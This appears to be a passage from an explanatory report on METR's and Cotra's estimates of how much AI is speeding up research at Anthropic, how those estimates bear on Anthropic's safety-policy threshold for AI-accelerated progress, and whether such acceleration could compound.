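METR's range across analyses is therefore consistent with almost any researcher uplift that people have proposed for Anthropic. Small differences in the speed of progress correspond to large differences in uplift because researchers are only one of several inputs to progress.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, makes a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She reasons that doubling the pace of AI progress requires an initial uplift of about 4× to 9×. Ideas get harder to find as research speeds up, so sustaining the faster pace for several months may now require about 10×.

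Cotra notes that this is close to the average of about 12× that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls. METR treated those polls, in which staff voted with emoji on Slack, as very loose evidence. The agreement adds little evidence, since people could have been reporting their speedup on tasks they would never have done without AI.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy gives these estimates a practical use. It sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that, in Cotra's account, has two conditions:

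1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
2. AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs.

The first condition requires a baseline and the second a counterfactual. METR compared current progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period. If Anthropic's fastest earlier rate was 1.2 times the average for that period, METR's 1.9× would be about 1.6× when measured against that rate, as the policy's definition requires.

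Anthropic's published reasoning has also depended on how uplift converts to overall progress. When the company announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff reported a 4× uplift, and it estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that, or about 40×. Greenblatt put the requirement at about 5×, and said that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implied about 8×. The uplift staff reported, if accurate, was close to Greenblatt's threshold but far from Anthropic's.

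METR reviewed two of Anthropic's risk reports. It criticized the February 2026 report for its weak survey, for counting a missing survey answer as a "no", and for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but based this partly on evidence that came out after the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

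The public version of the August report said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97× from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

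In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might soon meet the threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that the company already had. Because the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects, and requires only that AI be a plausible cause, the company could treat the threshold as met without first determining how much AI had contributed.

### Is the acceleration compounding?

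A forecast also depends on whether faster research speeds up research further. Suppose that in the past 12 months Anthropic made progress that would have taken two years at the old pace. If the current pace holds, the same amount of progress will take another 12 months. If the pace doubles each time that amount is completed, the next batch will take six months, the one after that three months, and the one after that six weeks, so all future batches together would take less than a year.

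Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence within a year, assuming that acceleration compounds. METR's assessment somewhat supports that assumption. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Staff also described early signs that AI might soon make important contributions to model training by itself, although it couldn't yet.

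But each batch may be harder than the last. In the example, if each batch needs twice as much research effort as the one before, the doubling of speed only keeps progress steady at 12 months per batch. If each needs 1.5 times as much, the next three batches take 9, 6.75 and about 5 months. Compounding therefore depends on whether research speeds up faster than new ideas get harder to find. A METR note from July 2026 discusses a model of whether this feedback could sustain itself.

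One year of index scores can't show whether progress will keep accelerating, because a lasting change to a faster but constant rate, or a jump followed by a smaller increase, could produce the same scores. To tell these apart, forecasters need to know how researcher uplift changes from one generation of models to the next. A developer trial can't measure this if each new generation leads people to withhold more of their work from the trial.
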